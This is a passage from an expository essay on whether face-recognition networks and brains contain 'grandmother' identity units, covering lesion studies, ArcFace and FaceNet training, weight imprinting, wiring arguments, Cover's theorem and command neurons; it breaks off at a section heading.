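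Bau and colleagues found a similar dependence on groups in a network that generates pictures of churches. Feucht and Bau report that switching off twenty tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Turning on the door units made the network draw extra doors, but only where a door made sense, never in the sky, so each unit's effect depends on the activity of the others.

In these experiments the weights stay fixed after units are removed, so the remaining units don't adapt, and whatever the network can still do relies on information that was already there. Compensation in the stronger sense, where the remaining units adapt, requires retraining. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* by deleting single weights instead of whole units. After they deleted the largest 10% of weights and retrained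 the rest, accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below its former level. Nearly all the lasting damage came from losing roughly the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from the loss of the other large weights. Otherwise, a weight's size was a poor guide to its importance, since at most about a quarter of the largest 10% were also among the weights whose individual removal hurt accuracy most.

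Ann's identity unit has no copy, and no other unit's output counts as an answer of "Ann". But it would probably be easy to replace. If the embedding still separates Ann from everyone else, a developer could attach a new unit and train only its 512 weights and one constant. Training a new unit could not restore a feature missing from the embedding.

### Units for faces in general

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one network on both faces and objects, then removed groups of face-selective units to test whether the two tasks relied on different units. They found that the network had divided itself into separate parts. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages served both tasks and the final ones were specific to faces, although the researchers had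 built in nothing about faces.

Category labels are not necessary for this either. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks trained only to give similar codes to altered versions of one picture and different codes to different pictures. The networks still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and removing each kind caused its own pattern of recognition failures. The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* presents this as evidence against a fully distributed code, in which recognizing anything would require all the units. Its figures average over the ten categories that suffered most from each lesion, so they show that the damage was concentrated but not how a typical category fared.

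*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (June 2026) describes Topo-Omni, a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, with face-selective units clustered together. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units impaired the model's recognition of faces. When 15% of the face-selective units were driven towards "face", the model reported a face in nearly every picture, regardless of what the picture showed.

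These experiments are strong evidence that selective units contribute to what the network does. But a unit that responds to every face is no more a grandmother unit than one that responds to every bed. Removing it would affect the network's response to Ann, Bea and Cal alike, and it can't help tell them apart.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, found category-selective units in all the trained networks among the 35 models they examined, but report that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the human brain. This does not contradict the lesion studies, because their lesions did not test what the network itself can recognize. For the average response of a brain region, one person's brain predicted another's with a correlation of 0.71, while the selective units reached 0.56.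 One reason for the gap was that the human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the networks' face units did not. Prince and colleagues did predict responses in the corresponding brain regions from such units, but a successful prediction can still be less accurate than one made from another person's brain.

### The Spider-Man unit in CLIP

CLIP, the model that Todorov and colleagues used to name their features, probably has the closest thing to a grandmother unit that a network has learned without an assigned label. CLIP learns by matching pictures with their captions and isn't given a list of people. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported a unit in the final layer of one version that responds to Spider-Man. According to Feucht and Bau, Goh and colleagues compared it to a neuron in a human patient that responded to pictures and drawings of the actress Halle Berry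 and to her written name.

Such a unit comes closer than Ann's to representing a concept, as Roy's stricter definition requires, because CLIP can process a comic-book drawing or a photograph of a printed name. Training on captions also tends to group these images, since the same name can accompany very different pictures. The developers did not assign the unit to a person, but caption writers supplied the names.

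Goh and colleagues identified the unit by generating images that activate it strongly and by finding pictures in a dataset that also activate it strongly. Both methods show what activates a unit most. They provide little information about its weakest response to Spider-Man or its strongest response to something else, and Bowers's measure requires both numbers. They also don't show whether CLIP would still recognize Spider-Man without the unit, and the experiments with beds and waterfalls suggest that it might do so quite often.

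Feucht finds the comparison with Halle Berry neurons a little odd, partly because CLIP's training pushes it towards concepts of this kind and partly because the neurons are in dispute. Even so, the Spider-Man unit has one advantage over Ann's, because later steps in CLIP can use its activation when comparing the code for the picture with the code for a caption. In a plain face classifier, the only step left after Ann's unit is choosing a name.

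## Recognising people for whom the network has no identity unit

A traveller at an automatic passport gate was probably not in the training set of the network that checks her face, so the network has no identity unit for her. The gate can still recognise her because such systems usually use only the embedding. This makes it less clear what an identity unit contributes to recognition.

### Enrolment, templates and thresholds

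A person joins such a system by enrolling. The network turns a photograph of her into an embedding, and the system stores this embedding as her template. If it has several photographs, it can store the average of their embeddings, as Deng and colleagues did. When somebody later claims to be her, the network computes the embedding h of a new photograph, and the system compares it with the template t by cosine similarity:

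cos(h, t) = (h · t) / (‖h‖ ‖t‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if h and t point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the photograph if the similarity is above a threshold.

Suppose Dee, who was not in the toy network's training set, enrols with a photograph whose embedding is (1, 1, 1). Her next photograph gives (0.9, 1, 1.1). The dot product is 3.0 and the two lengths are about 1.73 and 1.74, so the similarity is 0.997, and the system recognises her at almost any threshold.

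The identity layer fails on the same photograph. The logits are 1.9 for Ann, 2.0 for Bea and 2.1 for Cal, so the network names her Cal, with a probability of about 0.37. The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the three people who have units, with no option for "none of them". Requiring a minimum logit would not help, because Cal's unit responds more strongly to Dee (2.1) than to Cal's own photograph (2). This happens partly because Dee's embedding is longer than Cal's. With cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths, Cal's unit gives 0.85 for Dee and 1 for Cal.

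### What moving the threshold does

A system makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of one person. The photograph of Ann with her head turned, (0.8, 0.9, 0.3), and the odd photograph of Bea, (1, 0.7, 0.5), show how changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Ann's and Bea's templates are the embeddings of their first photographs.

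| Photograph and template | Similarity | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee's next photograph, Dee's template | 0.997 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ann with head turned, Ann's template | 0.969 | accepts | accepts | false non-match |
| Odd photograph of Bea, Dee's template | 0.963 | false match | false match | rejects |
| Ann with head turned, Dee's template | 0.930 | false match | rejects | rejects |
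| Odd photograph of Bea, Bea's template | 0.804 | false non-match | false non-match | false non-match |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 removes both false matches but adds a false non-match. No threshold can get all five right without a better embedding, because Bea's odd photograph is closer to Dee's template than to her own.

The choice of threshold depends on which mistake is worse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software, says in its slides that the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. In another set of slides, NIST adds that a system usually has one fixed threshold, since it can't adjust the threshold to whoever is in the photograph. The same threshold can therefore produce different error rates for different demographic groups.

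### Current accuracy

To compare algorithms fairly, NIST fixes the false match rate and measures the false non-match rate. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* gives the best results from the October and November 2026 updates. With one false match per million pairs of different people, the best algorithms wrongly rejected 0.14% of matching pairs when comparing visa photographs with pictures taken at a border. The best rate was 0.28% when both pictures came from a border and 3.72% for pictures from self-service kiosks, where travellers may not face the camera. The conditions therefore matter far more than the choice among leading algorithms.

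Searching for an unknown person is harder than checking a claimed identity, because the system must compare the photograph with everybody's template. If each comparison had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search through a million strangers' templates would produce at least one false match about 63% of the time. Searches therefore need a stricter threshold. They also depend on the accuracy of each comparison. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that newcomers to NIST's search tests must now meet a minimum standard at comparing pairs.

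### Training with and without an identity layer

Taigman and colleagues trained DeepFace to name more than 4,000 people, but they tested it mainly on whether two photographs showed the same person. Their simplest comparison was the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is their dot product after each is scaled to length 1. Their best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test with photographs of 5,749 people, was 97.35%. They reached it by combining several networks with a more elaborate comparison.

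Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, objected that this method is indirect. Developers train a network to name one set of people and then have to hope that the layer below also works for everyone else. They trained their network at Google without an identity layer, using photographs in threes: an anchor a, a second photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. For each triplet the loss is

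L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 0.2)

where a, p and n now stand for the embeddings, all of length 1. If the squared distance is 0.5 to the same person and 0.6 to the other person, the loss is 0.1, and training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart. If the second distance is 0.8, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, p), so ranking pairs by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity.

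Most random triplets already have zero loss, so Schroff and colleagues had to search for useful ones. Always using the most similar-looking stranger could make the network give every face the same output early in training. So they also used "semi-hard" triplets, in which the stranger is farther from the anchor than the matching photograph is, but by less than the margin of 0.2.

FaceNet was trained on 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people. With an embedding of 128 numbers, an identity layer for that many people would need about a billion weights, whereas one of the main FaceNet networks had 140 million in all. FaceNet had no identity units, even during training, and still reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, so a network can learn to recognize people without them.

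ArcFace brought the identity layer back. Deng and colleagues argued that the number of possible triplets increases very rapidly as the training set grows, and that useful ones are hard to find. An identity layer instead compares each photograph with one weight vector per person. Deng and colleagues trained the same network on the same half a million photographs by several methods. The table gives the percentage of pairs each version judged correctly on the standard test, on a test with large differences in pose and on one with large differences in age.

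| Training method | Standard test | Pose | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets, no identity layer | 98.98 | 91.90 | 89.98 |
| Ordinary identity layer | 99.08 | 94.39 | 92.33 |
| Identity layer with fixed lengths, no margin | 98.56 | 89.79 | 88.72 |
| Identity layer with fixed lengths and a margin (ArcFace) | 99.53 | 95.56 | 95.15 |

An identity layer alone does not explain ArcFace's advantage, since triplets did better than the version with fixed lengths and no margin. Deng and colleagues conclude that the margin is important. With a larger network and 5.8 million photographs, ArcFace reached 99.83% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Deng and colleagues had removed anyone who appeared in both the training and test sets, so the network had no identity unit for anyone in the test.

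Researchers still train networks this way. The four networks that Todorov and colleagues studied in 2026 include both convolutional networks and transformers, a newer design, and their developers trained all four with ArcFace or a related margin method, CosFace or AdaFace. It is unclear whether the commercial leaders in NIST's tests do the same, because the published rankings list error rates but not training methods.

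### How little the final weights need to learn

The localist argument from memory assumes that Ann's weight vector holds what the network has learned about her, but a final layer's weights may not need training. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, argue that for most tasks these weights can be fixed before training with little or no loss of accuracy. Only a single scale factor for the whole layer must stay adjustable. The weights can come from a Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles.

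In the toy network, one could fix Ann's weights at (1, 0, 0), Bea's at (0, 1, 0) and Cal's at (0, 0, 1) before training. Training would have to make the lower layers produce a large first number for Ann, second for Bea and third for Cal. Ann's unit would be as selective as before, but its weights would contain nothing about her face. Fixing the weights before training goes further than the digit network of Zhang and colleagues, whose final layer could be reset to its starting weights after training.

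Face networks are a harder case because an embedding of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles, far fewer than the number of people in a typical training set. But the directions don't have to be at right angles, and Deng and colleagues calculate that evenly scattered directions in 512 dimensions get closer together only slowly as their number grows from 10,000 to 100 million. There is probably enough room, then, for fixed weights. The drawback might be that a fixed layer assigns sisters who look alike to unrelated directions. The lower layers would then have to pull the sisters' embeddings apart, which could make the embedding less useful for strangers.

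When the final weights are trained, they may come to match the embeddings from the layer below. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described "neural collapse", a pattern that develops when training continues after a network classifies all its training pictures correctly. The embeddings of each category shrink towards their average, the averages spread out at equal angles, and each weight vector lines up with the average of its own category. The network then in effect picks the category whose average is nearest to the picture's embedding.

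The toy network has collapsed completely. Each person's embedding equals her weight vector, and the three vectors are 120 degrees apart once the overall average of (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) is subtracted. A full-sized face network can't reach this state, because at most 513 averages can be spread out equally this way in 512 dimensions.

For faces, how closely weight vectors and averages line up depends on the training method. Deng and colleagues found an average angle of 14 degrees between them in ArcFace and about 44 degrees in the version with fixed lengths and no margin. Individual photographs were still spread around their averages, lying about 38 degrees away in ArcFace.

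The angle of 44 degrees further weakens the argument from memory. Training adjusts Ann's weights to separate her from other people, so they can differ considerably from a summary of how she looks. Deng and colleagues note that without the margin, the average of a person's embeddings represents that person better than the weights of their unit do.

### Copying a template into a new unit

A localist need not give up at this point, because comparing a photograph with a template uses the same arithmetic as an identity unit. If ĥ is the new embedding scaled to length 1, and w_Dee is Dee's template scaled to length 1, then

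cos(h, t) = w_Dee · ĥ

The right-hand side is the logit of an identity unit with weights w_Dee and no constant. On this view, a system that stores Dee's template has gained an identity unit for her.

In *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights*, Qi, Brown and Lowe (2017) used this equivalence to teach networks new categories. Their method, weight imprinting, scales all embeddings and weight vectors to length 1, then copies the embedding of a new example into the final layer as the weights of a new unit. The network can then recognize the new category without further training. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025), which connects the method with neural collapse, describes a version that uses the scaled average of many examples' embeddings.

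If we imprint Dee on the toy network, her next photograph scores 0.77 for Ann, 0.81 for Bea, 0.85 for Cal and 0.997 for Dee, so the enlarged network identifies her correctly. On their first photographs, Ann, Bea and Cal still score 1 on their own units and 0.82 on Dee's. The scaling is necessary because if we copied (1, 1, 1) unscaled and left the other weights as they were, Ann's photograph with her head turned would score 2.0 on Dee's unit and 1.7 on Ann's, and the network would misidentify her as Dee.

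An imprinted unit represents a person less accurately than a trained one, because in ArcFace the embedding of a single photograph is usually much farther from the person's average embedding than her trained weight vector is. Averaging several photographs should bring the unit closer to that average. A system could also store several templates per person, perhaps one with glasses and one without. *Robust Weight Imprinting* discusses classifiers that keep several centres for each category. Dee would then have several units, which is somewhat closer to the thousands of mother cells in Lettvin's story.

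### Whether imprinting saves the grandmother unit

Dee's new unit meets some localist conditions better than Ann's original unit did. Its score has a fixed scale, so one can compare it with a threshold to decide whether a face is Dee's, without looking at anyone else's unit. If the unit is deleted, the system stops recognising Dee but still recognises everyone else. The unit also fits Bowers's restriction to familiar things, because enrolment makes Dee familiar to the system. Before enrolment, the system could match two photographs of her, but it had no record of who she was.

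The ease of making Dee's unit is also the best evidence that it is a readout. Copying one embedding changed nothing in the layers below, so those layers already provided all the information needed to tell Dee from Ann, Bea and Cal. Her unit stores that embedding, which is a distributed code, and measures how closely a new embedding resembles it.

It is also unclear whether Dee has gained a unit at all. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the two embeddings, so a program could treat the template as a unit's weights and the new photograph's embedding as its input, or the reverse, and still get a score of 0.997. It could also keep the template in an ordinary file and compute the score with a general formula that it uses for everyone. If a grandmother unit has to be a lasting part of the network, whether Dee has one would depend on how a programmer chose to store the template, even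 though the system would recognize the same people in each case.

Imprinting therefore supports the localist claim about memory better than the claim about recognition. A system that recognises Dee must store something specific to her, and a template meets that requirement whether it is kept in a file or in a unit's weights. But recognition still depends on the lower layers, which produce similar representations of her different photographs. Ann's trained unit has one advantage over Dee's copied one, because its errors helped to shape those layers during training. FaceNet's training achieved a similar effect without any such unit.

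## Where behaviour could be connected to the network

A face network only produces numbers. To make it open a door or greet a visitor, an engineer has to connect some of those numbers to an effector, the part that carries out the action, such as a lock, a loudspeaker or, in an animal, a muscle. The engineer can connect the effector to the identity units, the embedding or both, and that choice largely determines whether Ann's unit affects what the system does.

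### A food-serving machine with a lamp

Thomas and French accept that highly selective neurons exist but doubt that these neurons contribute to behaviour. They illustrate the doubt with an imaginary machine that serves food. It weighs a customer, measures cholesterol, blood sugar and heart rate, and records how tightly the customer squeezes a rubber ball. A neural network uses these measurements to activate one of four effectors, which fetch pie, salad, noodles or steak. A dietician has trained the network by grading its choices.

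The network also has a fifth output, which Thomas and French call the grandmother unit. Its weights come from the same training, but it has no connection to the effectors, or only a very weak one. It controls a lamp that turns red when the machine is about to serve pie, green for salad, yellow for noodles and brown for steak. If somebody removed this unit, the lamp would go out, but each customer would still get the same meal as before.

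The lamp's unit is a reliable indicator that plays no part in serving food, even though it learned in the same way as the units that do. (By localist standards it is not much of a grandmother unit, since it stands for four meals at four levels of activity. The argument would also hold with one lamp per meal, which would be closer to an identity layer.) But the unit could still affect other things. If a cashier charged customers by the colour of the lamp, removing the unit would change the bills. Thomas and French avoid this problem by counting only the activity of motor neurons, which drive muscles, as the end result. An artificial network has no such natural end point. Ann's score on a screen has no effect on an automatic door, but it determines whether a guard who reads the screen opens the door by hand.

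### Three wirings and what removal would do

Thomas and French describe three possible arrangements of grandmother cells and effectors, here the neurons that let us say "Hi, Grandma". In all three, a large group of neurons represents the grandmother as a distributed pattern and feeds the grandmother cells. "Dead-end" cells have no outputs, and the distributed group drives the effectors by itself. "Bottleneck" cells carry nearly all the input to the effectors. "Integrated" cells feed the effectors alongside the distributed group.

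Removing dead-end cells should change nothing, while removing bottleneck cells should eliminate recognition of the grandmother only. Thomas and French think the brain most likely has the integrated arrangement, and they predict that removing those cells would have little or no effect.

To put numbers on these predictions, suppose that a loudspeaker greets Ann whenever its total input, or drive, reaches 1.

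| Wiring | Drive from Ann's unit | Drive directly from the embedding | Total, intact | Total without Ann's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0 | 1 | 1: greets | 1: greets |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 0 | 1: greets | 0: silent |
| Integrated, strong embedding | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5: greets | 1: greets |
| Integrated, equal shares | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2: greets | 0.6: silent |

The two integrated systems have the same wiring diagram but give opposite results. Thomas and French's prediction depends on an assumption they state in passing, that the distributed group already activates the effectors fully. The wiring doesn't guarantee this, so the grandmother units in an integrated system are not necessarily idle.

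Even with a strong embedding, the effect of removing Ann's unit can depend on the photograph. Suppose a blurred picture of Ann cuts both contributions to 70% of their usual size. The intact system then has a drive of 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 and still greets her, but without her unit the drive is only 0.7 and the loudspeaker stays silent. An experimenter who tested only sharp photographs would conclude that the unit did nothing.

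A plain face classifier is a bottleneck, because it can produce Ann's name only through her unit. If the developers discard the identity layer after training, only the embedding can affect behaviour. Thomas and French suggest that idle grandmother cells could survive in the brain because they are too small a burden on an animal for evolution to remove them. Developers have more reason to remove idle units, because the identity layer can have tens of millions of weights.

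### When an effector can bypass the identity units

Removing a unit shows whether the system as built depends on it. For a large class of actions, though, an engineer could have built the system without that unit.

Let the loudspeaker's drive be a weighted sum of the logits, with one weight in the list u for each person. The algebra that made the logits redundant for a linear reader applies here too. With the identity weights in the matrix W and all constants at zero, it gives

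u · z = u · (W h) = (u W) · h

The engineer can multiply u by W once and use the resulting weights to connect the embedding directly to the loudspeaker. Each photograph then produces exactly the same drive as it would through the identity units. Constants in those units would only add a fixed amount to the drive.

In the toy network with three people, suppose the loudspeaker should greet Ann and Bea but not Cal. It could score each photograph by adding Ann's and Bea's logits, and greet anyone who scores above 2.5. Ann's and Bea's photographs each score 3, and Cal's scores 2. Setting Ann's logit to zero lowers her photograph's score to 1, so she gets no greeting. But Ann's and Bea's weight vectors add up to (2, 1, 1), so the loudspeaker could instead compute 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ directly from the embedding. The scores would be the same, but this calculation uses no separate unit for Ann that could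 be removed.

If the list contains only Ann, the loudspeaker's direct weights are w_Ann, and a localist can fairly reply that the loudspeaker has become Ann's identity unit. This reply is weaker for longer lists. In (2, 1, 1), Ann's weights have merged with Bea's, and no part of the connection is specific to either woman.

Identity units still make such a system easier for the engineer to change, though they don't affect whom the loudspeaker can greet. The engineer can add Cal to the list with one new connection from Cal's unit. With direct wiring, the engineer has to add all of Cal's weights to the loudspeaker's, which means changing about 512 numbers in a full-sized network.

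### A greeting list that needs a threshold

Some lists require more than a weighted sum. Suppose a two-number embedding places four people at the corners of a square, with Eva at (1, 1), Fay at (−1, −1), Gil at (1, −1) and Hal at (−1, 1). The loudspeaker should greet only Eva and Fay.

A direct connection fails here for the same reason that a weighted sum of pixels could not pick out the ridge of Ann's nose. With weights a and b, Eva's drive is a + b and Fay's is −a − b, which add to zero. Gil's drive of a − b and Hal's of b − a also add to zero. Because the two pairs have the same total, no threshold can have both Eva and Fay above it and both Gil and Hal below it.

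Now give each person an identity unit whose weights equal that person's embedding, and let the unit pass on only what exceeds 1:

r_k = max(0, w_k · h − 1)

| Photograph of | Eva's logit | Fay's logit | Sum of the two logits | Sum after the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fay | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eva's and Fay's weight vectors add up to (0, 0), so without thresholds their logits cancel for everybody, as the bypass formula predicts. Adding thresholds makes each unit respond only to its own person, so a loudspeaker that adds the two outputs greets the right people. Choosing the person with the highest logit and looking up the name on the list would also work. Bowers's account of recognition already includes a threshold, so the example suits the localist better than the ordinary identity layer does, since that layer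 usually has no threshold.

But solving the problem doesn't require one unit per person. A single unit that multiplies the two embedding numbers gives 1 for Eva and Fay and −1 for Gil and Hal, without distinguishing Eva from Fay. This list requires a step that is not a weighted sum, and thresholded identity units are only one way to provide it.

### How many people a direct connection can handle

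A counting theorem shows how often cases like the four corners of a square arise. The engineer Thomas Cover applied it in the 1960s to linear threshold units, which output yes if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and no otherwise. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many of the possible ways to label N points yes or no such a unit can produce.

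With N people there are 2^N possible lists, because each person can be on or off. Let C(N, d) be the number of lists that a unit with d weights can follow, with its threshold fixed at zero. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one person at a time. Each workable list corresponds to at least one flat boundary between the people on it and the people off it. If such a boundary can pass exactly through the newcomer's embedding, a tiny shift puts the newcomer on either side, so the old list gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise the newcomer can only go on one side, and the old list gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one of the d dimensions, so the lists that double number C(N, d − 1). This gives

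C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Starting from one person, for whom there are two lists, the rule leads to

C(N, d) = 2 Σ B(N − 1, k), for k from 0 to d − 1

where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of the embeddings are linearly dependent.

An adjustable threshold counts as one more weight, so the example with Eva and her companions has d = 3. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 workable lists out of 16. The two that fail are the list of Eva and Fay and the list of Gil and Hal.

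Suppose people arrive one by one, and a coin toss decides whether each goes on the greeting list. Cover showed that the number of people a direct connection from an embedding of d numbers can handle before it fails has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. The average is 2d, and at exactly 2d people the connection still works for half of all possible lists. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, calls 2d the "natural separating capacity". For an embedding of 512 numbers, it is 1,024 people, or 1,026 with an adjustable threshold.

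The change from success to failure is fairly sudden. Orhan's approximation gives the following shares of workable lists for d = 512.

| People | 950 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,050 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that a direct connection can follow | 99% | 78% | 50% | 21% | 1% |

With 512 people or fewer, every list works. With 85,000, as in the training set of Deng and colleagues, practically no random list does.

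Real lists are rarely random, though. Nearly all the lists that Cover counts include about half the people, whereas a greeting list might name 20 out of 85,000. A short list can be much easier to separate from everyone else, and so can a list based on appearance, such as everyone with a beard. But the theorem overestimates how many lists a boundary can separate, because it treats each person as a single point. Photographs of Ann spread out around her average embedding, and the boundary has to keep nearly all of them on the same side.

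The theorem also covers curved boundaries whose formula is a weighted sum of fixed measurements. An engineer could feed the loudspeaker the embedding numbers along with all their squares and pairwise products. For 512 numbers, this gives 131,841 weights, including the constant, and a capacity of about 264,000 people. That is roughly three times the number of people in Deng and colleagues' training set, and no unit is dedicated to any one of them. The counting argument therefore shows that long arbitrary lists need a nonlinear step, but not that they need identity units.

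Another advantage of identity units with thresholds is that they settle whether to greet a stranger. Cover examined how a linear threshold unit would classify a new point after it had learned a random list. For d = 512 and 1,024 people, about 95% of the lists the unit can learn don't determine whether to greet a stranger, because one boundary that fits the list would place her among the people to greet and another would not. With thresholded identity units, a stranger is greeted only if her face activates the unit of somebody on the list.

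### What triggers the action in a phone, a photo library or a watch list

In Face ID, Apple's system for recognizing a phone's owner, a face network leads directly to an action. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* lists unlocking, payments, purchases and app sign-ins among the actions Face ID can authorize. After the camera confirms that someone is paying attention to the phone, it projects thousands of infrared dots to measure the shape of the face. Part of the processor turns the measurements into what Apple calls a mathematical representation and compares it with the owner's enrolled representation, which covers several poses. Fortune (2017) reported at the system's launch that if the two match, Face ID signals the phone or app to let the user in.

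The trigger is thus a match with stored data about one person. The phone doesn't need to name anyone, and its owner was presumably not in the training set. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* says that neural networks trained for the purpose perform the matching, so the comparison may be more complex than a cosine with a threshold.

In Thomas and French's terms, the match is a bottleneck for unlocking by face, but it isn't enough. The system also checks for attention, and Apple describes a separate network that defends against photographs and masks. The lock behaves as if each of the three checks contributed 0.4 to a drive that must reach 1, so failing any one of them prevents unlocking.

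Face ID also keeps representations from some later unlocking attempts if they seem useful for future matching. The phone may therefore hold several records of one owner, and losing one might have little effect on whether it unlocks. Localists similarly argue that the brain has several copies of a grandmother cell, so losing one might have little effect on recognition.

A watch list resembles the problem of Eva and Fay more closely. Suppose a program compares a passer-by's embedding with the template of each listed person and raises an alarm if any similarity passes the threshold. It computes a thresholded score for each person and then combines the scores, as the wiring that solved the problem for the four people did. The list can include any set of people, however they are scattered in the embedding, and its operators can add or delete one person without changing anything else. However,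 the program has to make a separate comparison for every template.

Photo tagging also requires a different label for each person, so a single yes-or-no signal that somebody in the library is in the picture would not be enough. A program that tags photographs by comparing templates therefore has to keep each person's score separate until it has chosen a name. A signal specific to Ann then controls how her pictures are tagged, although it may be only the result of a calculation and not a lasting unit.

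### Command neurons

Neurobiologists who study movement have long had tests for whether a single cell controls an action. Stimulating certain neurons in crayfish, snails and other invertebrates produces a whole piece of behaviour, and researchers called these cells command neurons. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, complained that the term had become too loose, often covering any cell whose stimulation evoked a response. They proposed that a command neuron must be necessary and sufficient to start a particular behaviour.

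Their definition calls for three experiments. The researcher first records the neuron while the animal perceives the stimulus and responds, then removes the neuron and checks that the stimulus no longer produces the response. Finally, the researcher fires the neuron in its normal pattern, which should produce the complete behaviour.

Ann's unit in a plain classifier passes all three tests for the behaviour of printing "Ann". It responds most strongly to her photograph, the network never prints "Ann" without it, and forcing its logit high enough makes the network print "Ann" for a picture of anybody. A wire to the printer that carried only Ann's name would also pass, so the tests can't rule out that the unit merely relays the answer.

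The tests are more useful for telling the integrated systems apart. Suppose the experimenter fires Ann's unit by hand while the embedding contributes nothing. A unit that supplies 0.6 can't start the greeting alone, although the greeting depends on it, so it is necessary but not sufficient. If the unit and the embedding each supplied 1, either could start the greeting, so the unit would be sufficient but not necessary. The unit that supplies 0.5 beside a strong embedding is neither necessary nor sufficient with sharp photographs, but it can still determine whether the greeting starts with a blurred one.

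Kupfermann and Weiss (1990), in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, call a cell of this last kind a modulatory element. They call a group of neurons a command system if the group as a whole is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A member that produces part of the behaviour by itself is a command element, and one that produces nothing by itself but alters what the others do is a modulatory element. They recall an example from their own work, a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that seemed an ideal candidate for a command neuron because it had widespread connections and even branches to muscles. Stimulating it never evoked any behaviour, but it affected activity that was already under way.

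Few neurons have met both criteria since. *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila* notes that even the fruit fly's giant fibres, which trigger an escape jump, are necessary only for the fast form of take-off. Fish have a similar pair of cells, the Mauthner neurons. A single impulse in one of them contracts the muscles on one side of the body and bends the fish into a C. According to *The archerfish predictive C-start*, experimenters have repeatedly found that at least some equally fast and powerful escapes remain after these cells are destroyed. Other cells can evidently produce the same action, as in the system where the unit and the embedding each supply 1.

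Showing that a neuron is sufficient for a behaviour can also mislead, because firing it may activate other neurons. In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* (2024), Braun, Hurtak and colleagues used light to activate three small sets of a fly's roughly 1,300 descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. One set made flies walk forwards, one made them groom their antennae and one made them walk backwards. In each case, many other descending neurons also became active.

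To test whether these other neurons mattered, Braun and colleagues cut off the flies' heads, which flies can survive for hours, and stimulated the same axons below the cut. Stimulating the neurons for walking backwards still made the flies walk backwards. Stimulating those for walking forwards only made the abdomen contract, and stimulating those for grooming only brought the front legs towards the neck. The set for walking forwards connected directly to 32 other descending neurons, the grooming set to 23 and the set for walking backwards to 14. Nine further sets fitted the same pattern, in which the neurons with more connections depended more on other descending neurons to produce their behaviour.

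*Olfactory navigation in arthropods* describes the neurons for walking backwards as both necessary and sufficient, while Braun and colleagues class such neurons as sufficient only. Either way, the headless flies show a route missing from Thomas and French's three wirings, in which a selective cell switches on a larger population that then drives the muscles. Ann's unit can't work this way in an ordinary face network, because signals run only from lower layers to higher ones and there are no units above hers to switch on.

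Animals may not have one place where behaviour connects to perception. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the connections of about 160,000 neurons in a fly's brain and nerve cord. They estimate that motor neurons and other effector cells are influenced most strongly by sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and that longer connections coordinate these local loops. In their view, the regions for learning and navigation supervise action but are not essential to it. The estimates come from a simplified model of how signals spread through the wiring, and moving a leg is a very different task from recognizing a face. Still, the map does not support the idea that a fly's actions generally depend on the final output of one top layer, as the printed name does in a face classifier.

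## What face neurons in monkeys and humans show

Nobody assigns a brain cell to a person, so researchers have to record from cells to find out whether the brain has anything like an identity layer. They have looked mainly in the inferotemporal cortex and the medial temporal lobe. In monkeys, the inferotemporal cortex, at the end of the visual pathway, contains small areas called face patches, where many cells respond more to faces than to anything else. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, receives input from the visual areas and is essential for memory.

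### One axis per cell in the monkey's face patches

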